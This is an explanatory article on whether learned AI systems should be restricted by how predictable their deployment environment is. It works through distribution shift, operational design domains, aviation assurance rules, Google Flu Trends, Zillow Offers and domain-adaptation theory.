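# Predictability of the deployment environment as a criterion for restricting learned AI systems

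## What the predictability criterion says

The predictability criterion is a proposed rule that operators may run a learned model where its deployment environment is predictable, and that they or a regulator should restrict it elsewhere. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its deployment environment is everything outside the model that determines its inputs and the consequences of its outputs, including places, people, equipment and rules. Most AI safety tests examine only the model. The criterion also requires examining the environment, so an image classifier that is acceptable above a conveyor belt may be unacceptable above a battlefield.

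An aviation regulator might use such a rule to decide which cockpit functions a neural network may perform, and an engineer might use it to decide which roads a driverless car may enter. A military commander may have to judge whether to release, in a town, a weapon that picks its own targets. A hospital buying an alarm for a dangerous infection needs to know whether a system developed on other hospitals' patients will work on its own. They all have to decide before they have had much chance to see the system fail, and reading the program does not help much. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that conventional safety assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a design, whereas a large neural network may contain thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace back to a requirement. That leaves mostly the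 model's test record as evidence, and the tests were run under particular conditions.

The closest precursor to the criterion concerns human judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flawed judgement, Klein on field studies of experts such as fire commanders, and they expected to disagree. They instead agreed that the answer depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. They also found that the person's own confidence is an unreliable guide. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later applied a similar idea to algorithms, calling it the stable-world principle.

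### Training, testing and deployment

Developers of a learned model usually start with examples that pair an input with the correct answer, such as a loan application and whether the borrower repaid. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its outputs fit one part of the examples. In testing, the developers run the model on the other part, which played no role in training, and count the errors. Deployment is the use of the model on new cases, for which nobody yet has the correct answer.

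The test guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against a data collection that differs from the world, because the training and test examples both came from that collection. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish two inferences that readers of a test score tend to confuse. The first is from the training examples to further examples of the same kind, and the score measures how well it succeeds. The second is a human prediction that the place of deployment will resemble the place that supplied the data, and the score holds in deployment only if that prediction is true. They also argue that nobody can justify this prediction from statistical theory without circular reasoning, because the theory's guarantees, such as explicit error bounds, already assume that the two places are the same.

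Much of the field has assumed that the environment is stationary and that the model does not change after deployment. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this the closed-world assumption and describes it as rather naive for many real applications.

A good test score can be misleading. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The start-up had blood from patients, but healthy older men were harder to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. It would also have scored well on held-back samples from the same two groups, but it would have been useless in a clinic where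 the sick and the healthy are both old. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a milder case in which a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays did well on data from its home hospital and significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, conclude that any claim about performance should state the conditions of use. On their view, "This car crashes less often than human drivers" is incomplete without the road, weather and traffic conditions under which the car's crash rate was measured.

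### Stability, regularity and coverage

"Predictable" conflates three properties that do not always occur together. Stability means that the process producing inputs and outcomes does not change over time. Regularity is the degree to which the available inputs determine the outcome, which can be low even if the process is stable. Coverage is how fully training and testing represented the conditions in which the model is used.

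A fair lottery is stable but has no regularity. If the organisers draw six numbers from forty-nine in the same way every week, each of the 13,983,816 combinations is equally likely, and a thousand years of past draws would not improve anyone's guess.

A process can be stable and highly regular even when what one observes changes constantly. The water in a harbour is always moving, but its motion follows the moon and the sun so closely that a port can print its tide tables a year ahead. A bus timetable is regular without being stable, because it fixes every scheduled departure on any given day but applies only until the company issues a new one.

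Coverage can fail even when the environment is stable and regular. Suppose a warehouse keeps the same shelves, pallets and routes all year, and its owner trains a robot's camera system on recordings from May to September. Every December, low sun through a roof window whites out part of the floor for some minutes on a few afternoons. The effect on the camera is perfectly regular, but the recordings don't include it. Kahneman and Klein give the human example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding. Fire is fairly regular, and experienced crews read it well, but their experience does not include a fire like this one.

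The distinction matters because the defects show up at different times. Low regularity shows up in the test score, so a model for predicting lottery numbers fails in the laboratory. Saria and Subbaswamy mention attempts to predict behavioural traits from photographs of faces as a case where the data do not contain the answer. Poor coverage and lost stability can occur without lowering the test score. Saria and Subbaswamy also note that a classifier can have high average accuracy while doing very badly on a group with few examples in the data. If the data contain no examples of a group, breaking down the score will not reveal the problem. A high score is therefore decent evidence of regularity under the tested conditions but weak evidence of coverage and stability.

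Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building and using an algorithm touch on all of these points. They include confidence that the chosen variables are adequate, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

### A loan model before and after a change in the law

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data that trained a model and the data it meets in use; when such a difference builds up over time after deployment, it is called drift. Writing x for the input and y for the correct answer, the probability of meeting a particular pair is

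p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how common that input is and p(y | x) is how likely the answer is, given the input. Either factor can move. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) gives the standard pair of definitions. In covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In concept shift p(y | x) changes while p(x) is stable.

A hypothetical bank shows the difference. Before a new law takes effect, 90% of its applicants have a steady salary, and 5% of those default. The other 10% have irregular earnings, and 20% of those default. The bank's model predicts both rates correctly, and if the bank lends to everyone, 6.5% of its loans default.

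Suppose a law requires banks to open their lending to freelancers, and people with irregular earnings become half of all applicants, but their default rate stays the same. This covariate shift nearly doubles the share of bad loans, to 12.5%, yet the model's estimate for each applicant is still correct. Suppose instead that the law makes it easier for people with irregular earnings to write off debts in bankruptcy, and their default rate rises from 20% to 40% while the mix of applicants stays the same. Under this concept shift, the share of bad loans rises less, to 8.5%, but the model now estimates every irregular earner's risk at half its true value. The applications look the same as they did before the law, so comparing new applications with old ones would not reveal the problem.

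The remedies differ too. After a covariate shift, developers can refit the model with each old example weighted by how much more or less common its kind has become:

β(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

In the bank's case, each irregular earner in the old data would count 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each salaried one 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 times. Dive into Deep Learning points out that this reweighting requires new inputs but no new answers, so the bank could do it within weeks. The reweighting also requires coverage, meaning that every kind of new applicant appeared in the old data, because the weight is infinite where p_old(x) is zero. Concept shift has no comparable repair. The textbook's extreme case is a world in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight while the pictures stay the same. No method could detect this from the pictures alone, and the developers would have to collect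 new labels. Most real changes are more gradual, and the textbook recommends updating the existing model with new data.

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, applicants find out and wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Through this feedback, the model's outputs change the environment and therefore the data people later use to judge or retrain the model. Someone assessing the environment before deployment could have correctly called it stable.

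### Declared limits, frozen models and retraining

The car industry uses an operational design domain (ODD) as its standard way to declare the conditions in which a system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE and mentions limits of geography, weather and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a fixed area, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Declaring an ODD makes coverage manageable, because developers know which conditions they have to record and test. But unpredictable events can still happen within those conditions, such as a water main bursting at noon in a 25-mile-per-hour zone.

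How long the deployment environment must remain stable depends on whether the model changes. A frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned AI", keeps its parameters fixed during use. A continually learning model, which the FAA calls "learning AI", adjusts its parameters while it operates. Retraining is a separate, reviewable step in which developers fit a new version to newer data to replace the old one. The FAA's roadmap permits retraining for learned AI if every new version goes through safety assurance, which limits how often new versions can be released. A continually learning model has no finished versions to examine, so the FAA wants assurance to address the learning process, and it still regards how to do this as a research topic.

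If a model is frozen, its environment must stay within the tested conditions for as long as the model is in service, so the FAA expects developers to consider operating conditions over the whole product lifecycle. If the model is retrained, the environment only has to stay within the tested conditions until the next version.

### A ban, a duty or a warning

In its strongest form, the criterion bans any use of a learned model outside a predictable environment. The proposed prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons takes this form. Such a ban requires an authority that can sort environments into predictable and unpredictable ones in advance, and a reason to think that whatever replaces the model will do better. The evidence on the second point counts against a ban. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert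 judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were more accurate in 8. The tasks were generally noisy or highly complex. The algorithms were often wrong, but less often than the experts, mainly because they applied weak clues consistently. Kahneman and Klein give loan approval as an example of a barely predictable task that algorithms should take over.

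These results are evidence against banning a model merely because outcomes are hard to predict. They are much weaker evidence against banning one because conditions are changing, since a rule that applies old clues with perfect consistency will keep applying them after they stop working. Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor algorithms for this reason, but they concede that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

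A weaker form of the criterion requires developers to declare the conditions in which their system works and to keep it within them. The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 17 December 2025, would do this for cars. According to the unofficial summary in Congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act*, manufacturers would have to define an operational design domain, submit it to the road-safety regulator, publish it and ensure that their systems do not operate outside it. Similarly, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries lie, whether testing covered abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift. Such a duty does not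 require anyone to certify that the world is predictable. It places the burden on the developer, who may choose a domain small enough to defend. Its weak point is enforcement, because a system has to detect that it has left its domain and then do something safe.

In its weakest form, the criterion is only a warning. An unpredictable environment gives a hospital or a commander a reason to run a local trial, keep a person in charge or discount the vendor's test score, but the criterion forbids nothing. Kahneman and Klein's original advice was of this kind. Wrongly assessing the environment does little harm under this version, but nobody has to act on a correct assessment.

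How strong a rule the criterion can support depends on three questions. The first is whether predictability separates safe uses from unsafe ones, since models may also fail in stable environments and succeed in volatile ones whose variety their developers had tested. The second is whether anyone can assess predictability beforehand, when a missing condition is by definition one that nobody recorded. The third is whether retraining changes the answer by letting a model keep up with a changing environment. The invented bank suggests one limit to retraining. It would learn of the new default rate only as loans went bad, perhaps years after the law took effect, and until then it would have nothing new to train on.

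## Forecasting flu and house prices

The best-known version of the predictability criterion is Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist excerpt from his 2022 book, he writes that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. His usual examples are chess and Go. He applies the principle to every algorithm that predicts an uncertain future from the past, so he does not expect bigger or newer models to be exempt.

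Gigerenzer turned the principle into a restriction in an undated interview, Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*. He advised anyone offered an AI product to ask first whether the situation is stable or uncertain and, if it is uncertain, to "keep away from current AI applications and solve these problems yourself". Evidence that a simple algorithm beats a complex one supports the principle, but only a comparison of AI with people could support the advice.

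### Bias, variance and change

His reason for the principle is that a complex model fits patterns in past data that will not recur. Statisticians describe this problem with two quantities, bias and variance. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample from one unchanging population. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around their average, because every sample contains different accidents. The expected squared error of a prediction is

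bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part of the outcome that no forecaster could know. Extra adjustable parameters tend to lower the bias and raise the variance. Suppose a model with many parameters has no bias and a variance of 9, while a fixed rule is always off by 2 and has no variance. Leaving the noise aside, the rule has the smaller error, 4 against 9. With a hundred times as much data the model's variance might fall to 0.09, and then the model would win easily. This is why Gigerenzer's condition mentions large amounts of data as well as stability.

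The calculation assumes that the population never changes, so even in a stable world a complex model can predict less accurately than a simple rule if it has too few examples. Change causes a separate error, because even a model with no bias and no variance describes the population as it was before the change. Google Flu Trends, Gigerenzer's favourite case, involved both problems.

### Google Flu Trends

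The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its reports arrive one to three weeks late. People with a fever often search the web the same day. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the current share from those searches, with a delay of about one day.

Its engineers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They tested 450 million candidate models against past CDC figures and settled on 45 queries. The model combined these into a single number q, the share of all searches that were flu-related, and converted it into an estimate v of the share of doctor visits:

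log(v / (1 − v)) = a + b · log(q / (1 − q)).

This formula has only two fitted constants, a and b. Most of the complexity, and most of the opportunity to fit coincidences, came from choosing 45 queries out of 50 million. Some queries tracked winter and had nothing to do with flu. The engineers removed by hand searches about high-school basketball, because its season coincides with flu season.

Google fitted its Flu Trends model to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the held-back 2007 to 2008 season, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Cook, Conrad and colleagues, from Google and the CDC, later wrote in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011) that this result suggested the model was not overfitted. But every outbreak in the data was ordinary seasonal flu, so the test could not show how the model would perform in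 any other kind of outbreak.

In spring 2009 a new virus, H1N1 or swine flu, began spreading in the United States out of season. From late March to early August the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures was only 0.29. Cook and colleagues report that over the whole pandemic the model underestimated flu visits by an average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times its average error in the six previous seasons.

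Their breakdown of the searches shows how this happened. Searches about complications of flu, such as "pnumonia" [sic], made up 42% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people searched less for pneumonia and bronchitis than the number of flu visits would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the visits closely. A given volume of the searches the model used therefore corresponded to more doctor visits than before, which is a concept shift. It was also a failure of coverage, since the training data contained no summer outbreak.

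In September 2009, Google released a revised model that used about 160 queries. It kept only 11 queries from the original and used more that were directly about flu symptoms. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the first wave, which was in its training data, and 0.985 with the second, most of which was not. But from August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and around the peak of the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's figures.

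The causes of the overestimates remain uncertain, partly because Google never published the search terms. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity. Google may also have altered the model's environment by changing its own search engine. In February 2012 it announced that people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough would see possible diagnoses, which may have prompted more searches about flu.

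Cook and colleagues described annual updates, but *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists no revision between 2009 and August 2013. Google revised the model again in August 2014 and discontinued the service in 2015.

### A rule with one observation

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested Google Flu Trends against a rule with no parameters at all. Gigerenzer was one of the authors. Their rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the share in the CDC's report for last week. They scored both methods on every week from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015 by mean absolute error,

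MAE = (1/n) · Σ |p(t) − o(t)|,

where p(t) is the prediction for week t, o(t) is the CDC's figure and n is the number of weeks. The error was 0.38 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.20 for the rule. For scale, flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits in an average week, so someone who always predicted zero would have had an error of about 1.8 points.

The CDC corrects its figures for weeks after releasing them, and the main comparison used the corrected figures. With the figures as first released, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42, so the rule's lead did not depend on the corrections. However, the rule used the latest CDC report, which Google's model did not use.

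Another result in the same paper suggests that the successful rule worked because it used fresh data, not because it was simple. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting that each week would match the same week a year earlier. That rule is just as simple and also has no parameters, but its error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's.

The econometrician Jennifer Castle makes this her main objection in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), arguing that forecasters need adaptability to shifts, which both simple and complex models may have or lack. She supposes that the quantity to be forecast varies around a mean μ, which then jumps to μ* without the forecaster noticing. A model fitted to the old data will be wrong by about μ* − μ in every later period until someone updates it. The last-observation rule is wrong by that amount only in the period of the jump,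 because its later predictions already include the new mean. But it also copies the previous period's random noise into each forecast, which doubles the variance of its error.

Suppose flu normally accounts for 2% of visits, with random weekly variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a new virus raises the average to 4%. A model that always predicts 2% has a mean squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 before the jump and 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 after it. The last-observation rule has a mean squared error of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 throughout, except in the week of the jump. Its error is therefore twice the fixed model's before the jump and less than an eighth of it afterwards. After a jump of any size, the rule has a lower error than the fixed model if the jump is larger than the standard deviation of the weekly variation.

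This is a precise version of Gigerenzer's point, and it also shows the rule's limits. Castle notes that the rule cannot keep up with an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, last week's number is always half of this week's. She also notes that a highly complex model won the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite evidence for the principle from outside medicine. In a 1998 comparison by William Sherden, economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules at predicting government spending, which is very stable, but less accurate at predicting interest rates, which are volatile. Another of their examples is a rule that the historian Allan Lichtman fixed in 1984, which predicts US presidential elections by adding up a short list of factors. They credit it with predicting every winner from then on,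 including Donald Trump in 2016, but in 2024 Lichtman used it to predict a win for Kamala Harris, and Trump won.

### Refitting the flu model every week

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents a flu model that is both complex and adaptable. ARGO combines past CDC reports with the volumes of individual search terms. Every week it refits its weights to the previous two years of data, so old search habits drop out of the training set. A penalty on large weights sets most of them to zero, and ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 candidate search terms each week. Google's model had combined its search terms into one number, so it could not shift weight from a term that had stopped predicting flu to one that still did.

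Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with the same last-observation rule that Gigerenzer's group later used. Their test covered 29 March 2009 to 11 July 2015, when the rule's mean absolute error was 0.201 percentage points. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the rule's error, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than the rule.

| Method | Whole period | Swine flu, 2009 | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
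|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 | 0.77 |
| Past three weeks of CDC data, refitted | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's error is about 0.13 percentage points, against 0.20 for the one-observation rule and 0.37 for Google Flu Trends. Google Flu Trends' good result in 2009 deserves little weight, because Yang and colleagues warn that the revised model may have been trained on data from that outbreak. According to *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, a research report from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the one-observation rule was more accurate than every version of Google's model in every year. But in Yang's figures, which count only the weeks of the flu season, Google's model was more accurate in each of the last two seasons, including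 2014–15.

ARGO also made errors when conditions changed. In the week ending 2 May 2009 it underestimated the new outbreak because data from past flu seasons lowered its estimate. A week later it had corrected the error by giving less weight to past seasons and more to searches. At the height of the 2012–13 season a surge in searches also caused errors, and ARGO missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends.

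A weakness of the test is that the researchers designed ARGO after Google's failures were public and ran it on past data. ARGO used only data that would have been available before each week, but its designers already knew which mistakes to avoid. Later work by Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) gives some reassurance. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, they extended the method to US regions, tested it up to March 2018, and found that its error was 30% lower than that of the best alternative they tried.

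Fresh data could also have made Google's own model much more accurate. Kandula and Shaman fed its estimates and the CDC's latest reports into a random forest, a learned model that averages many decision trees. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, the worst season. Since a random forest is itself complex, the improvement did not come from switching to a simple rule. Most of the error therefore came from running a fixed model for years without checking it against reports that appeared every week.

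Gigerenzer's group accepted part of this in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos et al., 2022). They agreed that forecasters can combine simple rules with big-data methods and that the relation between simplicity and adaptability needs systematic study. But they doubted that statistical safeguards against overfitting would help with unexpected shocks, and pointed out that Google's model had failed even though its search terms had been cut from 50 million to 45. This is a fair objection to selecting terms once, but it does not apply to a model that selects them again every week.

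Flu is an unstable environment in which a fairly complex learned model beat the simple rule, and a regulator who barred learned models from it would have excluded the most accurate method in the test. ARGO was possible because the CDC publishes the actual flu figures every week. *Emphasizing the Match Between Computer Model and Operating Environment* (Kutter, 2024) describes an insurance problem without this advantage. Florida had about 9% of US property insurance claims around 2022 but about 81% of the lawsuits over them, so insurers there badly want to predict how a lawsuit will end. The outcomes depend on state law, which changed repeatedly, and cases often take years. By the time an insurer has outcomes to train a model on, they may reflect rules that no longer apply.

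### Zillow Offers

Zillow is a US property website that has published automated price estimates, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses based on its price models. An owner described a house online and Zillow made a cash offer. If the owner accepted, the company did some repairs and put the house back on the market. The offer depended on a forecast of the house's sale price several months later, and Zillow bore the loss if the forecast was too high.

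US house prices rose very fast in the first half of 2021, then more slowly. Zillow bought more than 9,000 houses in the third quarter and sold only about 3,000. On 2 November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

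Barton's explanation fits the stable-world principle well, but a company has an obvious motive to blame the market before its own decisions. A rival explanation, which economists call adverse selection, requires no change in the market. Owners know about problems that are missing from a model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. Suppose twenty houses on a street look identical in the data, but ten are worth $380,000 because of hidden defects and ten are worth $420,000. A model that values each at $400,000 is right on average. If the company offers $400,000 for all of them, the owners of the better houses refuse and the owners of the worse ones accept, so it overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. A test of the model on all twenty houses would reveal no bias, because the bias arises only when owners choose whether to sell.

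Adverse selection alone does not explain the timing, since owners had known more than Zillow from the start and the large write-down came only in 2021. The two causes may have reinforced each other. When prices level off but the model still predicts a rise, the company's offers become generous and more owners accept them. The company then buys the most houses when its forecasts are furthest above the market. An error about the whole market also affects every house in the same direction, so it does not cancel out over thousands of houses as individual errors tend to. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss each cause produced without Zillow's internal records.

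Zillow kept publishing Zestimates after it stopped buying houses. It restricted one decision and left the model in use, even though the housing market was equally unpredictable for both activities. A reader misled by a bad Zestimate can ask an estate agent or look at what the neighbours' houses sold for, but a bad offer commits the company to a purchase, and owners are most likely to accept offers that are too high. The predictability criterion could account for this difference if the deployment environment included the consequences of errors, so that a web page and a purchasing department counted as different environments. The criterion would then depend mostly on how much harm an error does and who can exploit it, and no longer on predictability alone.

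### People as the alternative

Gigerenzer's advice to solve uncertain problems yourself assumes that people solve them better than algorithms do. Neither case tests this, because the flu studies compared algorithms with other algorithms, and Zillow stopped buying houses instead of handing the purchases over to human valuers.

Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper gives reasons to doubt the assumption. They call an environment highly valid if clues that a person could identify have a stable relationship to what happens next. By their account, medicine and firefighting are fairly valid, while the future price of a single stock and the distant political future have close to zero validity. A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker is valid because skilled players win over time, although they cannot know the next card. Where validity is low, an expert's intuition deserves no more trust than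 a model's output.

They conclude that algorithms have the clearest advantage over people where predictability is either very low or very high. In noisy environments, algorithms do better because they are more consistent, which is also why they did better in the clinical comparisons. Where the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as it is for an automatic train between airport terminals, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. The case for using an algorithm therefore does not steadily weaken as predictability falls.

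The evidence goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians' predictions and statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. The 136-study meta-analysis that Kahneman and Klein cite is part of the same line of research. Many of the formulas that outperformed people were very simple, which agrees with Gigerenzer's preference for simple rules, but the results still favor formulas over human judgment.

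Meehl also described the kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula may predict from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home. A person can use a fact that is too rare to appear in the formula's data. This helps when conditions change suddenly, but only if the person recognises which surprises matter, and people who override formulas often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

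Forecasting tournaments now compare AI systems with people on questions about elections, conflicts and markets that Gigerenzer would class as uncertain. Each season, the forecasting website Metaculus runs a cup in which entrants give probabilities for dozens of events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 cup, and an AI system has since won a seasonal cup for the first time. One cup is weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people, because luck can strongly affect results over a few dozen questions, but it is much stronger evidence that AI can be useful under uncertainty.

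Gigerenzer has not changed his position. The notes to an undated interview with him, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, list chess and translation as tasks that suit AI and repeat that it falters under uncertainty. But AI forecasters of this kind typically search the latest news before they answer. Although their parameters may be months old, they reason from information that is hours old, so they can respond to a change without being refitted, as the one-observation rule can.

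## What a stable environment guarantees in theory

Google Flu Trends passed its test on held-back data with a correlation of 0.97, then failed when a new virus arrived. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a model's past errors predict its future ones, explains how both could happen. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) notes that most of the theory's guarantees assume every training and test example comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, developers get a guarantee, but it covers less than a safety regulator would want.

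### The held-out test

Suppose developers finish a model and then test it on n fresh examples from the distribution it will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the gap between the error they measure and the true average error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|test error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test examples and 1.4 points for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The model's complexity does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same for a neural network that nobody can interpret as for an equation with two constants. The best theoretical argument for the predictability criterion is therefore that, if the environment stays the same, a regulator can trust a test score without understanding the model.

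The conditions are strict, however. The developers must not have used the test to choose between candidate models, because the best of a hundred scores is partly due to luck. The examples must also be independent, which rules out 10,000 consecutive frames of one video. Finally, the test and deployment share a distribution only if the environment is stable and the test examples cover the conditions the system will meet, so the warehouse recordings that left out December would not qualify.

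Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to average error, which can hide rare failures. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model that always fails in that situation has an average error only 0.01 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that never fails in it. Even a model that makes no errors in 10,000 test cases could have a true error rate as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3/n for n test cases), which would mean 300 errors a day if it makes a million decisions a day.

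The test error also counts every mistake equally. Developers can measure average loss instead, but then the margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and the worst has a loss of 1,000. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 14, while a model that makes ordinary mistakes 2% of the time has an average loss of 0.02. A model that also causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 cases has an average loss of about 0.12, six times as high. Yet there is a 37% chance that the test contains no catastrophe, in which case the two models look the same.

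Some newer methods guarantee something about the predictions themselves, under much the same condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, discusses conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the distribution of the data. The proof requires the examples used for calibration to be interchangeable with those the model encounters in use, so the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution shifts between the two.

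### A spam filter for a new user

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when the distributions differ. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on the email of a group of current users and then give to a new user. The group's mail is the source and the new user's mail is the target. For any filter,

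target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ.

The source error is the share of the group's mail that the filter misfiles, which an ordinary held-out test can estimate.

The divergence uses filters of the same type as the developers' to measure how different the two mailboxes are. Any two such filters have one rate of disagreement on the group's mail and another on the new user's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of filters. It doesn't depend on which emails are spam, so developers can estimate it from unlabeled emails by training another classifier to tell the two mailboxes apart. If that classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

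The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter of this type could reach, meaning its error on the group's mail plus its error on the new user's. It is small if one filter would suit everybody. Nobody can calculate it without knowing what the new user regards as spam.

The proof takes three steps. Call the filter that reaches λ the shared filter.

1. On the new user's mail, the trained filter is wrong at most as often as the shared filter is wrong, plus as often as the two disagree.
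2. They disagree on the new user's mail at most half the divergence more often than on the group's mail.
3. On the group's mail they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two source errors combined.

Adding these up leaves the trained filter's source error, half the divergence and the shared filter's two errors, which together make λ.

Suppose the trained filter misfiles 2% of the group's mail and the divergence is 0.10. Suppose also that the best shared filter would misfile 1% of the group's mail and 2% of the new user's, so that λ is 0.03. The bound is then

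0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10.

The filter will misfile at most 10% of the new user's mail, and the actual share may be much lower.

In practice the ceiling is higher, because developers have to estimate the divergence from samples. With m unlabelled emails from each mailbox, Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance of

4 · √( (2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. A linear classifier with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10. At 95% confidence, 100,000 emails from each mailbox would give an allowance of about 0.20, which is twice the whole bound just calculated. For a model type with a VC dimension of a million, a billion emails from each mailbox would still leave an allowance of 0.83. The formula is therefore no use for certifying a large neural network. Its value is in showing what the error after a move depends on, and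 which part of that developers can observe.

### The same mail with different answers

Now suppose the new user receives the same mix of mail as the group but regards newsletters as spam. Newsletters make up 20% of the mail, and the group wanted them.

The divergence is 0 because the emails have the same distribution. But any filter handles each newsletter wrongly for either the group or the new user, so λ is at least 0.20. The trained filter disagreed with the group on only 2% of the mail, so it must deliver newsletters amounting to at least 18% of the mail, all of which the new user counts as errors. Another theorem in the same paper limits the error to the source error plus the share of answers that changed, which is 22% here. The filter's error for the new user is therefore between 18% and 22%, up from 2% for the group.

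A developer who watches only the incoming mail will not notice this concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs do not. If the developer also assumes that λ is still 0.03, the formula gives a bound of 0.02 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.05, less than a third of the real error. Stable inputs are evidence that a model is still safe only if there is a separate reason to think the correct answers have not changed.

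Ben-David and colleagues expect correct answers to differ little between environments in practice. This is reasonable for their language examples, because a word that is a noun in a newspaper is usually also a noun in a medical report, but much less reasonable for loan defaults after a change in bankruptcy law. An inspector applying the predictability criterion would have to know which of these cases a new use resembles, and could not learn that from the inputs.

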